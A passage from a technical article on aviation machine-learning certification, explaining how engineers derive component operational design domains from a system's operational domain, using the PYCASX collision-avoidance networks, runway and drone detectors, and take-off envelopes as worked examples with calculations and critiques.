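| Dynamic elements | Include | Aircraft type | Aeroplane |
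| Dynamic elements | Include | Density of other aircraft | At most 0.06 per square NM |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 kn |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Own vertical rate capability | At least 2,000 ft/min |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Own turn rate capability | At least 3° per second |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Pilot type | Pilot, remote pilot |

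The shorter version leaves out heading and the limits on acceleration. In free route airspace, operators plan their own routes between set entry and exit points. ADS-B is a system that aircraft use to broadcast their position.

The speed and range figures are consistent. Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close at 1,200 knots, or 20 nautical miles per minute, so a range of 20 nautical miles gives at least a minute's warning. At the maximum density, a circle of that radius would contain about 75 other aircraft (π × 20² × 0.06). The OD does not limit how many of them may be on a collision course at once, even though the degraded scenario arises when there are two.

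The airspace class row comes from the ConOps statement that PYCASX operates in European class C airspace, which is controlled airspace open to both instrument and visual flights. The OD keeps the class but omits the restriction to Europe, because its latitude and longitude rows cover the whole world. Either the ConOps is too narrow or the OD is too wide, and the engineers would have to decide which before collecting traffic data.

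The ConOps requires PYCASX's own aircraft and every other aircraft to carry ADS-B, and the communication rows follow from this requirement. PYCASX cannot check that the requirement is met because it has no other means of detecting traffic. An aircraft without ADS-B would therefore put the flight outside the OD, possibly without the system or its pilots noticing.

Werner excludes geography and structures from the OD because the ConOps is based on the assumption that class C airspace contains neither, and because PYCASX does not take terrain into account when choosing an advisory. However, an airspace class specifies which flights may enter and what service controllers provide, not what terrain lies within it. Mont Blanc rises to about 15,800 feet, above the OD's lower limit of 10,000 feet. The engineers should state a minimum height above terrain or name the separate system that warns of terrain.

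The turn rate row conflicts with Werner's scenarios. In a level turn, the bank angle φ depends on speed v, turn rate ω and gravity g through tan φ = vω/g. At 450 knots, a typical airliner's cruising speed, turning at 3° per second requires a bank of about 51°, but airliners rarely bank beyond 30°. An airliner cruising to Berlin, as in those scenarios, would therefore probably fall outside the OD.

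The vaguest row excludes any "adverse conditions" in the weather. Werner means only conditions that prevent the aircraft from performing as the system expects. PYCASX is a last resort, so it should work in all other weather. A pilot might read the phrase much more broadly, to include thunderstorms, heavy rain or moderate turbulence.

The difference matters because "exclude" means the crew must not use the system. A crew that read the row literally might switch PYCASX off near a line of thunderstorms, when other aircraft are leaving their planned routes to get around it. A clearer row would exclude weather in which the aircraft cannot reach the vertical rate and turn rate that the OD requires. Pilots would still need the limits in terms they can use in flight, such as a level of icing or turbulence, and engineers would have to work them out for each type of aircraft.

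## Deriving the component's operational design domain

The operational domain (OD) of PYCASX describes whole flights in 37 rows. Each of its neural networks receives only a few numbers about one other aircraft at a time, so engineers have to work out which rows affect those numbers, and in what form. The result is the operational design domain (ODD) of each ML constituent.

EASA sets an objective at each end of this work. Under CO-06, the applicant analyses the system's functions, breaks them down and allocates them to the lowest level of the design. Under DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the constituent's ODD and traces them to the corresponding parameters of the OD, where there are any. EASA does not prescribe the steps in between. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner and colleagues, proposes a procedure that comes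 down to eight steps:

1. Decompose the system's functions and allocate each one to a component.
2. Sort the OD parameters into physical ranges and influences on the distribution of the data.
3. Drop the parameters that the component's function does not need.
4. Convert the others into quantities that the component perceives.
5. Add the characteristics of the sensors.
6. Look for further parameters with a domain model and existing data sets.
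7. Record the distribution of each parameter and the source of its data.
8. Trace each parameter to the OD.

### Allocating functions

Engineers identify functions first because a component's operational design domain needs to include only the conditions that affect what the component does. Werner and colleagues recommend naming each function with a verb and a noun, as generally as possible. For example, "sense position" is preferable to "read GPS" because it leaves the choice of sensor open. Engineers keep splitting functions until none can be split further.

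PYCASX has three main functions. It detects other aircraft using GPS and ADS-B, determines whether a collision is imminent and what to do about it, and presents the advisory to the pilots through a display and a speaker. Only the second function uses machine learning, and only for part of its task. Conventional software calculates the closest point of approach and reconciles the advisories when several aircraft are in conflict. The networks choose the best advisory against a single aircraft, called the intruder. One network, VCAS, chooses vertical advisories and the other, HCAS, chooses horizontal ones. They learn from different data sets, so each is an ML constituent with its own ODD.

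Machine learning has an even smaller share in one of EASA's worked examples, a camera-based landing aid from the company Daedalean. The example lists 22 lowest-level functions and allocates two of them to the neural network, which finds the runway in an image and then computes the runway's geometry from a cropped version. A conventional processing unit performs most of the other functions, including tracking the runway from one image to the next and deciding whether to enable the output.

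The allocation affects what the ODD has to describe. Because tracking happens outside Daedalean's network, EASA can list the operating parameters for single images. If the network did the tracking, its ODD would also need parameters for how images follow one another, such as the frame rate and how far the runway may move between frames.

### Sorting and dropping parameters

A physical range limits a number, as the OD's altitude row does. An influence on the distribution changes how often values occur. Flight rules are an influence. Neither network receives them as an input, but pilots flying under visual flight rules manoeuvre differently, which changes the mix of climb rates and turns in the data.

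Engineers adjust a range to suit the component's function. They keep an influence largely so that the data team will collect data under that condition and record that it did so. Some parameters do not fit neatly into either group, and Werner and colleagues leave these to the developers' judgement. Aircraft type, for example, limits the possible climb rates and also affects how pilots fly.

The derivation for VCAS keeps the airspace class, flight rules and route type as influences. It drops the rows on terrain and structures because a separate system warns of those. It also drops the airspace's altitude, latitude and longitude limits because VCAS resolves a conflict in the same way wherever it happens.

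That last reason applies to VCAS but not to every vertical adviser. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry today, uses larger vertical margins at higher altitudes. A network trained to reproduce its advisories would need absolute altitude, even with the same OD. Whether a row is irrelevant depends on how the function is designed, so engineers should record the reason each time they drop one.

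Werner and colleagues do this for some rows but not for the density of other aircraft. They probably dropped that row because each network deals with one intruder at a time. However, denser traffic seems likely to change how encounters begin, so under their own sorting rule there was some reason to keep it.

### Converting altitude for the vertical adviser

VCAS needs the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The OD allows each to be anywhere from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, so subtracting one altitude from the other would give a range of −56,000 to 56,000 feet. Most of that range would be useless for training, because aircraft so far apart could not meet in the time VCAS covers.

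Werner and colleagues therefore derive the limit from the maximum vertical rate, 5,000 feet per minute, and the maximum time to the closest point of approach, which is 60 seconds. Written out, the calculation is

maximum relative altitude = 2 × 5,000 ft/min × 1 min = 10,000 ft.

The factor of two covers the worst case, in which one aircraft climbs and the other descends towards it. If an intruder is 12,000 feet above, the two aircraft cannot reach the same altitude within the minute, so VCAS has no conflict to resolve. The ODD row runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet because the intruder can be below or above.

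The VCAS ODD replaces the rows for horizontal position, speed and heading with the single number that VCAS receives, the time until loss of separation, which ranges from 0 to 60 seconds. Horizontal position, speed and heading together determine this time, which is how soon the two aircraft will be close horizontally.

### Converting position for the horizontal adviser

HCAS instead drops the vertical rows and keeps those for horizontal speed, horizontal acceleration and the aircraft's ability to turn. Six other rows of the OD become three in the ODD. Latitude and longitude become a distance and an angle to the intruder, and the two headings presumably become the relative angle between the aircraft.

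The distance runs from 0 to 122,000 feet. Werner and colleagues give no calculation for the upper limit, but the reasoning of the vertical case leads to almost the same figure. The following reconstruction is not theirs. It starts from the head-on closing speed of 1,200 knots:

maximum distance = 1,200 NM/h × (60/3,600) h = 20 NM

20 NM × 6,076 ft/NM ≈ 121,500 ft, or 122,000 ft rounded to the nearest thousand.

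The limit may instead come from the OD's requirement for an ADS-B range of at least 20 nautical miles, which would give the same distance without reference to speed.

The speed rows in the HCAS ODD should specify ground speed, with a limit that allows for wind. They repeat the OD's airspeed limit of 600 knots but name GPS and ADS-B as the data sources, and GPS measures speed over the ground, which includes the effect of wind. An airliner flying at an airspeed of 480 knots with a 150-knot tailwind is well inside the OD, but its GPS speed is 630 knots, which is outside the ODD's range. The 20-mile distance limit would not have to change, because a wind that carries both aircraft equally does not affect their closing speed.

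The time until loss of separation appears in both ODDs with the same name and range, but it probably means something different in each. A vertical adviser needs the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and a horizontal adviser needs the time until they are close vertically. A data team working only from the two tables could easily calculate the wrong one, so each row needs a definition as well as a name.

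The table below compares the OD with both ODDs. "Each aircraft" means the OD has one row for the user's own aircraft and one for the intruder.

| Rows in the OD | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace class, flight rules, route type | Kept | Kept |
| Type of each aircraft | Kept | Kept |
| Altitude of each aircraft | Converted to relative altitude, −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Dropped |
| Latitude, longitude and heading of each aircraft | Dropped | Converted to distance, 0 to 122,000 ft, and two angles, −180° to 180° |
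| Vertical rate and vertical acceleration of each aircraft | Kept | Dropped |
| Horizontal airspeed and acceleration of each aircraft | Dropped | Kept |
| Own vertical rate and vertical acceleration capability | Kept | Dropped |
| Own turn rate and turn acceleration capability | Dropped | Kept |
| Altitude, latitude and longitude of the airspace | Dropped | Dropped |
| Geography, structures, adverse weather | Dropped | Dropped |
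| Satellite positioning, communication type and range | Dropped | Dropped |
| Density of other aircraft, pilot type | Dropped | Dropped |
| No row in the OD | Added: time until loss of separation, pilot reaction time, GPS inaccuracy of each aircraft | Added: the same four rows |

VCAS keeps 11 of the 37 rows, merges two others into one and gains four, for a total of 16. HCAS also keeps 11 and gains four, but its conversions produce three rows, for a total of 18.

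GPS and ADS-B are no longer parameters, but both ODDs list them in a column for the source of the data. Adverse weather no longer has a row, and neither ODD has any row under the environment heading, although the capability rows still exclude weather that keeps the aircraft from climbing or turning as required.

Both converted ranges rely on physical quantities that the system's designers had already chosen. In other cases, the constituent's developers choose its inputs, possibly by trial and error. In a EUROCONTROL project, one of EASA's use cases, a network predicts how fast an aircraft will climb or descend. The developers tried encoding the names of the departure and destination airports but found that latitude and longitude worked much better. An OD for such a system might list airports, while the ODD would need coordinates. A range for each coordinate would include points in the open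 sea, so the list of airports would still be useful for checking the data.

### Adding sensors and missing concepts

The first four steps can only produce parameters that were already in the OD in some form, but sensors add others. Werner and colleagues suggest considering a sensor's type, position and orientation, and properties such as its resolution and signal-to-noise ratio. For PYCASX, they add one characteristic, GPS inaccuracy, with a row for each aircraft, and set both rows to "none". They reason that GPS is very accurate and that large errors, such as those from solar storms, are uncommon at high altitude.

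Setting the error to zero is hard to justify for a system meant to handle rare events. Taken literally, the zero-error assumption also puts every real GPS receiver outside the ODD. With even a modest range of errors, engineers could have tested, for example, whether an advisory flips from "climb" to "descend" when the intruder's reported altitude changes slightly.

The row for relative altitude has a more serious gap, because its source cell is blank. ADS-B position messages normally contain pressure altitude, which altimeters calculate from outside air pressure, but Werner and colleagues assume that ADS-B reports an altitude from satellite positioning. At cruising level, the two can differ by more than 1,000 feet, depending on air temperature. If PYCASX subtracted one from the other, the relative altitude could be wrong by that much. Engineers who had to complete the source cell would have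 had a good chance of noticing the mismatch, and could have required pressure altitude for both aircraft.

The next step is to find conditions that are in neither the OD nor a sensor's specification. To do this, Werner and colleagues draw a domain model, a diagram of the things involved in an encounter, their attributes and the relations between them. Theirs has two main entities, the user's own aircraft and the intruder, each with a position, a velocity and satellite positioning. The user's own aircraft also has a pilot, whose reaction time was the only new parameter they found this way. They set it to zero, as in earlier research.

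They also recommend tracing the path of each sensor's signal and noting everything that can affect it on the way. For ADS-B, the path runs from the intruder's GPS receiver, through its transmitter and the air, to an antenna on the user's aircraft. An engineer who traced this path would probably ask how old a position is when it arrives and how many messages get lost, but neither ODD has a row for position age or message loss.

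Existing data sets are the last source of parameters for the ODD. Werner and colleagues advise using them only to discover missing parameters. An ODD written from an old data set would have the same gaps as the data, which may not represent the conditions in which the new component will operate. The data set behind the original VCAS contains only four attributes of an encounter besides the advisories, and all four were already in the ODD.

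### When the component sees images

Engineers can calculate most of the networks' parameters from the PYCASX OD. For a component that works from camera images, they can do this for only some conditions. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a component that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. At system level, the paper defines a cone of approach with six ranges. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway's aiming point, its vertical path angle is between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and its lateral position, yaw, pitch and roll also have limits.

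The images are much harder to delimit. Their first version of the component's ODD is the infinite set of all possible images from an aircraft landing on an extremely large set of runways. They call this version "unexploitable", and nobody could check a data set against it.

Geometry helps derive some of the component's operating conditions. The aircraft's position and attitude and the camera's focal length determine where the runway appears in the image and how large it looks. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so a marking at the aiming point looks about 37 times as wide at 0.08 miles as at 3 miles.

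The same geometry shows a conflict between the two levels. Cappi and colleagues require the whole runway to be visible, and they put the aiming point 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. At the minimum distance of 0.08 nautical miles, the aircraft is only about 150 metres from the aiming point, so it has already crossed the start of the runway, which a forward-facing camera can no longer see. Either the minimum distance or the visibility requirement has to change, although each looks reasonable by itself.

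No such formula exists for weather. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into measurable properties of the image, such as contrast and brightness, with ranges wide enough to cover all the weather the system supports. They also want a written rationale for each translation. The rationale matters because these properties don't identify the weather that produced them. Mist lowers contrast, but so do a dirty lens and poor exposure. A data team given only the contrast range could satisfy it without ever flying in mist, so the team also needs the weather condition.

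EASA gives further examples of parameters that belong to the ODD alone. They include blur from camera vibration and, for a component that listens, the sensitivity and directionality of its microphone. A pilot has no use for any of these, so none would normally have a row in the OD. For Daedalean's landing aid, EASA names parameters at both levels:

| Level | Parameters |
|---|---|
| OD | Altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to runway, time of day, weather |
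| Added in the ODD | Brightness, contrast |

EASA describes the two additions as a minimum. It gives no ranges for the eight parameters in this list, so the example shows where each parameter belongs but not how to set its limits.

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers at both levels for a ground-based system that watches for intruding drones. At system level, the drones measure between 0.5 and 1 metre, the site is urban, suburban or countryside, the time is between 6 am and 10 pm, and the light ranges from sunny to slightly cloudy. At constituent level, a drone covers between 20 and 400 square pixels of the image, and the average brightness lies within a set range. Another parameter limits how finely textured the image may be, with a range that covers backgrounds from clear sky to grass.

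The size parameter shows how several conditions can merge into one. If a camera's focal length is expressed in pixels, then roughly

width in pixels = width in metres × focal length ÷ distance in metres.

A limit in pixels therefore combines the drone's size, its distance and the choice of lens. The units also need care, because the ODD puts 95% of the drones between 20 and 100 square pixels, while Belcaid and colleagues check their data against boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 square pixels. One of the two must be a mistake, and a data team would not know which.

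Engineers can also keep the component's ODD in terms of the aircraft's flight parameters. Torens, Gupta and colleagues do this in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* for a drone that looks for people on its landing site. Their ODD consists of an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll of up to 10 degrees either way. Each limit indirectly constrains a property of the image. At 50 metres, a person looks 40% as large as at 20 metres. High speed can reduce image quality, and tilting the drone changes the perspective.

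These parameters are convenient because the drone's flight controller already measures all four, but they describe only the drone's motion. Torens and colleagues name time of day and image brightness as further properties but do not set limits for them, so a flight at dusk could fully satisfy the ODD. The limits also depend on the lens, since a longer focal length would make people appear larger in the image at the same altitude.

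### Conditions that engineers can only describe in words

EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, will need a semantic definition (one in words) rather than a numerical range. Its examples include weather conditions and the period of the year. It wants experts to review these definitions as well as the numerical ranges.

Engineers can sometimes define the words by measurements. Torens and colleagues describe a language for ODDs in which "light rain" applies when droplet size and rainfall rate are both below set values. They also point out that a condition that is easy to write can be hard to detect. For example, an ODD for a road vehicle may distinguish cobblestones from concrete, but a sensor may not be able to.

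A condition such as weather belongs in the ODD even if the component cannot identify it. Werner and colleagues explain that the weather in an image may never be a separate input to the model, but the developers have to make sure that the data set includes it. Somebody can still record the weather on the day of the flight.

Cappi and colleagues sort the concepts that appear in the data into necessary, supportive, irrelevant and false-positive ones. For a runway detector, a straight motorway could be a false-positive concept, because the detector might mistake it for a runway. The motorway would then belong in the ODD even though it has nothing to do with landing. Developers do not know in advance which patterns a network will rely on, so any list of these concepts is partly guesswork until they have trained and tested a model.

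This points to a more general objection to deriving the ODD from the OD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which also deals with camera-based landing, argues that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the operational domain well. It adds that the limits of a system-level ODD do not always match the limits that matter in the data. If so, the procedure is weakest for the components that most need it.

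PYCASX barely tests this objection, because its networks replace tables whose inputs engineers had already defined. Cappi and colleagues provide better but mixed evidence, since the geometry of the approach carries over to the image but the weather does so only loosely. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* instead derives the ODD from data when the conditions are hard to state beforehand. Engineers will probably need both methods for a camera. They can use the OD to choose which flights to collect data from, then use the data to find which properties of the images vary.

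### Why the distribution column stays mostly empty

Werner and colleagues fill in the distribution only for constants, so it is blank in nine of the 16 VCAS rows and 11 of the 18 HCAS rows. They therefore rate their own set of parameters as only partly meeting DA-03.

Engineers cannot get the missing distributions from the OD. Relative altitude may lie anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 feet, but aircraft in cruise usually fly at assigned levels 1,000 feet apart, so the values should bunch around multiples of 1,000. How tightly they bunch depends on how many aircraft are climbing or descending, and engineers can learn that only from records of real traffic or a model based on those records. A single distribution may not be enough. Cappi and colleagues note that the distribution of weather differs between Toulouse and Montreal, so a runway detector may need a separate distribution for each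 airport.

Still, engineers can specify a distribution before they have a data set. Belcaid and colleagues required the positions of drones to be spread evenly across the image. In their first data set, 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre, so it did not meet the requirement. If they had copied the distribution from those data, checking the data set against it would not have revealed the problem.

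The even spread is meant to make the component find drones at the edges of the image too, not to predict where drones will appear in service. A radar normally points the camera towards the drone, so in service most drones may well appear near the centre, but Belcaid and colleagues ignored the radar because it is unreliable for small objects. Werner and colleagues instead use the column for the distribution from which they assume the data come. A component could need both, one distribution for training and another for estimating its error rate in service. The column should make clear which of the two it contains.

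A provisional entry is better than a blank one. For relative altitude, it might read "expected in service, from radar recordings of cruising traffic, to be confirmed". The data team would then know what to look for, and a reviewer could ask whether the recordings suit the intended airspace.

### Tracing each parameter to its origin

DA-03 requires tracing to the OD only "when applicable", which leaves open what to do with a parameter that has no counterpart there. Werner and colleagues consider the tracing requirement fully met, since they derived the ODD from the OD step by step. But their tables have no column for it, and a reader has to work out the links from the text. For the VCAS parameters that did not come straight from the OD, such a column might look like this:

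| VCAS parameter | Origin | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | OD: altitude and vertical rate of each aircraft | 2 × 5,000 ft/min × 1 min |
| Time until loss of separation | No row in the OD; possibly ADS-B range and airspeed | 20 NM ÷ 1,200 kn = 60 s |
| Pilot reaction time | ConOps, through the domain model | Assumption from earlier research |
| GPS inaccuracy | Sensor characteristics | Assumed to be none |

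The 60-second limit in the second row has no stated origin. Werner and colleagues write that the limit on relative altitude follows from values in the OD, but the OD contains no time limit. The ADS-B range and the maximum airspeed together give exactly 60 seconds, which may be the source of the limit or a coincidence.

The reason for the 60-second time limit matters when the OD changes. Suppose the manufacturer raises the required ADS-B range to 30 nautical miles. If the time limit follows from the range, it becomes 90 seconds, the limit on relative altitude rises to 15,000 feet, and the data team has to collect encounters it previously left out. If the designers chose 60 seconds for another reason, both limits can stay as they are.

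## Setting ranges and dependencies at each level

The VCAS table gives separate ranges for relative altitude and time until loss of separation, but the network receives both values together. Engineers therefore have to decide which combinations of values belong to a domain, as well as the limits of each value.

### Boxes and regions

A domain with two parameters is an area on a graph, and each further parameter adds a dimension. If every parameter has its own range, independent of the others, the domain is a box:

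B = {(x₁, …, xₙ) : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i}

A set of conditions is in the box if each value lies between its own lower and upper limits, whatever the other values are.

A dependency removes part of the box:

D = {x in B : x satisfies every dependency}

Kaakai and colleagues note that an OD or ODD is often smaller than the region its ranges span. For example, the OD of PYCASX allows visual flight and altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. European rules generally keep visual flights at or below about 19,500 feet, so these ranges include visual flights that cannot legally take place. Adding the dependency "if visual, then at most 19,500 feet" removes 83% of the altitude range for visual flights.

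The overall altitude range is still 10,000 to 66,000 feet, because instrument flights can use all of it. The box and the smaller region have identical ranges, so a reader who sees only the ranges cannot tell which the engineers meant.

### Comparing the ODD with the OD

Engineers can compare the two domains only if both are expressed in the same quantities. Let T be the conversion from system-level conditions to the component's inputs, such as subtracting one aircraft's altitude from the other's. T(OD) is then the set of inputs the component can receive while the system is inside its OD.

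If the ODD equals T(OD), the component covers everything the system does. For example, the VCAS ranges for vertical rate repeat the OD's limit of 5,000 feet per minute up or down.

If the ODD lies within T(OD), the component may receive inputs it was not designed for. EASA allows this so that the component can be limited to conditions in which its model performs well enough. For relative altitude in VCAS, T(OD) runs from −56,000 to 56,000 feet and the ODD from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. Another part of the system must handle inputs outside the ODD, or the system's OD must be narrowed.

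The ODD can also exceed T(OD) in exceptional cases, when engineers train a model on a wider range of data than it will need. Werner and colleagues, citing EASA, explain that a broader range of data can improve the model's performance and stability. A model often fits worst at the edge of its data, where it has examples on only one side. Engineers who need a model to work up to Mach 0.4 might therefore train it up to Mach 0.45. They should mark the extra range as for training only, or someone may later copy 0.45 into a monitor as the operating limit.

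An ODD can be wider than the OD in one parameter and narrower in another, in which case neither domain contains the other. Werner and colleagues expect the ODD to start as a subset of the OD, because engineers take its first version entirely from the OD. It may grow beyond the OD as engineers add detail.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have published three different boxes for VCAS. One is from Werner and colleagues, another is in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen and colleagues), and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the third. The last row of the table gives the highest closing rate multiplied by the longest time for each box, following Werner and colleagues' formula.

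| Parameter | Werner and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues | Stefani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±10,000 ft | ±3,000 ft | ±1,500 ft |
| Own vertical rate | ±5,000 ft/min | ±3,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±5,000 ft/min | 0 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min |
| Longest time | 60 s | 40 s | 60 s |
| Largest gap the aircraft can close | 10,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 6,400 ft |

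Werner and colleagues' altitude range was designed to match the gap. Christensen and colleagues' range extends 1,000 feet beyond it in each direction, and Stefani and colleagues' range stops far short of it. If an intruder is 3,000 feet above the user's aircraft and descending at 1,500 feet per minute while the user's aircraft climbs at the same rate, they will reach the same altitude in 60 seconds. The encounter enters Stefani and colleagues' range only after 30 seconds, when the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart vertically.

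The narrower range could be acceptable if the remaining 30 seconds give the pilots enough time, but engineers would have to record that reason. Stefani and colleagues chose their numbers only to demonstrate a method, but a team that borrowed published ranges without the reasons behind them could easily end up with the wrong ranges.

### Nested envelopes for take-off

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate nested domains with an aircraft's flight envelope, which is the OD. They allocate the take-off part to a subsystem that uses machine learning, then refine it for the constituent and again for the model. The constituent's domain covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, although heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. The model's domain has the same Mach range, but its altitude range starts at 0 feet because data on take-offs below sea level are too scarce to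 train the model.

This leaves the range from −1,300 to 0 feet inside the constituent's ODD but outside the model's. Kaakai and colleagues require that the constituent receive and process inputs from this range and that the model not receive them. The constituent therefore needs a way to produce an output without the model.

| Altitude at take-off | Model | Constituent | Subsystem around it |
|---|---|---|---|
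| Below −1,300 ft | Must not receive the input | Must not receive the input | Has to handle the input some other way |
| −1,300 ft to just below 0 ft | Must not receive the input | Has to process the input without the model | Passes the input on |
| 0 to 15,000 ft | Processes the input | Passes the input to the model | Passes the input on |

Kaakai and colleagues suggest that the constituent's pre-processing could filter out these inputs before they reach the model, and that an alternative function could take over. If the subsystem diverted the inputs before they reached the constituent, the constituent's ODD should also start at 0 feet, because the constituent would never process them.

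The alternative function would probably be ordinary code. It might not be able to do the whole job because its output is cruder, but that output may be good enough for a few unusual airports. If so, the requirements should specify how well the constituent has to perform in the strip, because users will otherwise expect it to perform as well there as it does with the model.

Ordinary flights can pass through the strip. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport is about 11 feet below sea level, so an aircraft taking off there would start in the strip and leave it seconds after lifting off. The constituent would then have to switch from the alternative function to the model at one of the busiest moments of the flight. If the two gave different outputs, the constituent's output could jump at the switch.

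The definition of altitude matters even more. Flight envelopes normally use pressure altitude, which assumes a standard air pressure at sea level. When the actual pressure is 1,030 hectopascals, as it can be in settled weather, an aircraft on a sea-level runway has a pressure altitude of about −450 feet. If the example uses pressure altitude, every coastal airport is sometimes in the strip. Flight records would then include many take-offs at altitudes just below zero, and only the lower end of the strip would be short of data.

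### What a dependency changes

The constituent's two ranges define a rectangle, but Kaakai and colleagues draw its ODD as an irregular pentagon. They note that the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is infeasible because there is no runway at that altitude where an aircraft could stand still.

They give no equation for the missing corner. For illustration only, suppose a straight limit runs from Mach 0 at 10,000 feet to Mach 0.2 at 15,000 feet. This line is invented. For Mach numbers below 0.2, the dependency is

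altitude ≤ 10,000 ft + 25,000 ft × Mach.

It cuts a triangle from the model's box:

area of the triangle = ½ × 0.2 × 5,000 = 500

area of the box = 0.4 × 15,000 = 6,000

share removed = 500 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 8%.

The dependency leaves both ranges unchanged, but the maximum altitude of 15,000 feet can no longer occur together with the minimum Mach number of 0. The data team does not have to look for take-offs at high altitude and low Mach, and testers do not have to explain why there are none. The dependency also helps a monitor detect faults. If the airspeed sensor sticks at zero while the aircraft climbs through 14,000 feet, airspeed and altitude are each within range, but the dependency excludes the combination, so only a monitor that applies the dependency would detect the problem.

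The dependency also affects whether the ODD fits inside the OD. Zero speed and 15,000 feet are each acceptable somewhere in the aircraft's envelope, so checking each range separately would find no problem. But the two are not acceptable together, so an ODD that allows every combination of speed and altitude within its ranges extends beyond the OD at that point.

A badly chosen limit can exclude airports that the aircraft needs to use. The invented line, which begins at 10,000 feet, would exclude take-offs from El Alto in Bolivia, at about 13,300 feet, and Daocheng Yading in China, at about 14,500 feet. Engineers should start from the highest runway that the aircraft will use. A line beginning at 14,500 feet would remove only about 0.8% of the area of the model's box. Engineers should also record the reason for the limit, because it depends on today's airports and a new runway could change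 it.

When there are many parameters, dependencies that each exclude a small area can together exclude much of the box. If ten parameters form five separate pairs, and a dependency removes a twelfth of the area for each pair, about 65% of the ten-dimensional box remains.

### Impossible and unimportant combinations

Werner and colleagues used the maximum closing rate to limit relative altitude, but only for the longest time. The same reasoning gives a limit for every shorter time:

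|relative altitude| ≤ 10,000 ft/min × time until loss of separation.

With six seconds left, two aircraft can close an altitude gap of at most 1,000 feet. On a graph of relative altitude against time, the region that satisfies this rule covers half of the rectangle formed by the two ranges.

Stefani and colleagues call such a dependency deterministic because it follows from the laws of motion. They identify another based on whether the two aircraft are moving vertically towards or away from each other. Constraints of this kind reduce the number of combinations that need verification by roughly 60%. They remove a combination only if it is provably infeasible or not critical, and keep it if they are unsure.

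Infeasible and non-critical combinations need different treatment in an ODD, however. Removing an infeasible combination, such as takeoff from a runway at 15,000 feet, has no effect in service because it never occurs. But a non-critical combination, such as an aircraft that will pass 8,000 feet overhead in six seconds, could reach VCAS many times a day. If engineers remove it from the ODD, they also need conventional code to keep it away from the network, as with the strip below sea level. Otherwise, a network not trained on such inputs might issue a descend advisory for no reason.

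Aircraft that are moving apart can start to converge if their vertical rates change. The OD of PYCASX allows vertical acceleration of up to a third of g, so an intruder climbing away at 5,000 feet per minute could level off in about 8 seconds and be descending just as fast after about 16. Engineers could safely ignore diverging aircraft only when too little time remains for such a reversal.

Other dependencies are stochastic, so engineers have to estimate them from data. For instance, temperature and humidity vary together, but no exact formula connects them. Stefani and colleagues would remove very unlikely combinations only if the certification authority agreed to relax the requirement for complete coverage. They also warn against confusing correlation with cause. If all the recorded landings in snow happened to be at airports with long runways, the data would suggest that snow occurs only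 at such airports, but an aircraft could still encounter snow at an airport with a short runway.

### What a table of ranges cannot express

Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their OD and ODD tables can represent only the union of all ranges, meaning every value admissible under at least one condition. They give flight rules as an example of a condition that may restrict other parameters. The altitude row in the PYCASX table therefore has to include the highest altitudes flown under instrument flight rules.

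The tables also cannot express conditions that involve time. Two aircraft that each climb or descend at no more than 5,000 feet per minute can change their relative altitude by at most about 167 feet in a second. If their relative altitude reads 500 feet and then 3,500 feet a second later, something is wrong with the data. Each reading on its own satisfies the table, so only a rule about the sequence of readings would catch the error.

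Werner and colleagues consider both kinds of condition necessary in an OD or ODD but leave them to future versions of their format. As a first remedy, they suggest SysML v2, a modelling language for systems engineering, which could give the descriptions a precise structure. Engineers could then translate the result into formal logic and check it with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist.

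For example, to check whether an ODD fits inside an OD, an engineer would use the solver to search for a point in the ODD but outside the OD. For the rectangular take-off domain, the solver could return Mach 0 and 15,000 feet. If it proved that no such point existed, the ODD would fit.

A solver would also catch errors that readers tend to overlook. At one point, Kaakai and colleagues give the altitudes in their strip as −1,300 ft ≥ altitude > 0 ft, which no altitude can satisfy. A reader can guess that the inequality signs are reversed, but software that used the inequality as written would treat the strip as empty.

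Werner and colleagues concede that the translation makes verification more complex. Pilots would presumably still read the table while the solver used the logic, so somebody would have to keep the two consistent. A solver uses only the parameters it is given, so it cannot detect that GPS spoofing is missing from them.

### Deriving the region from data

Engineers can write down only the dependencies they know about. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, first posted in January 2026, argues that a parameter's range may be obvious, while its connections with other parameters can be almost impossible to define beforehand, especially if they depend on something as complex as weather. Christensen and colleagues therefore use a tool called autoSAFE to construct the region from recorded conditions.

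The tool first sets some records aside for later and removes duplicates from the rest. It then centres a bell-shaped function on each remaining record. For a single parameter, the function for record i is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² ÷ 2σᵢ²),

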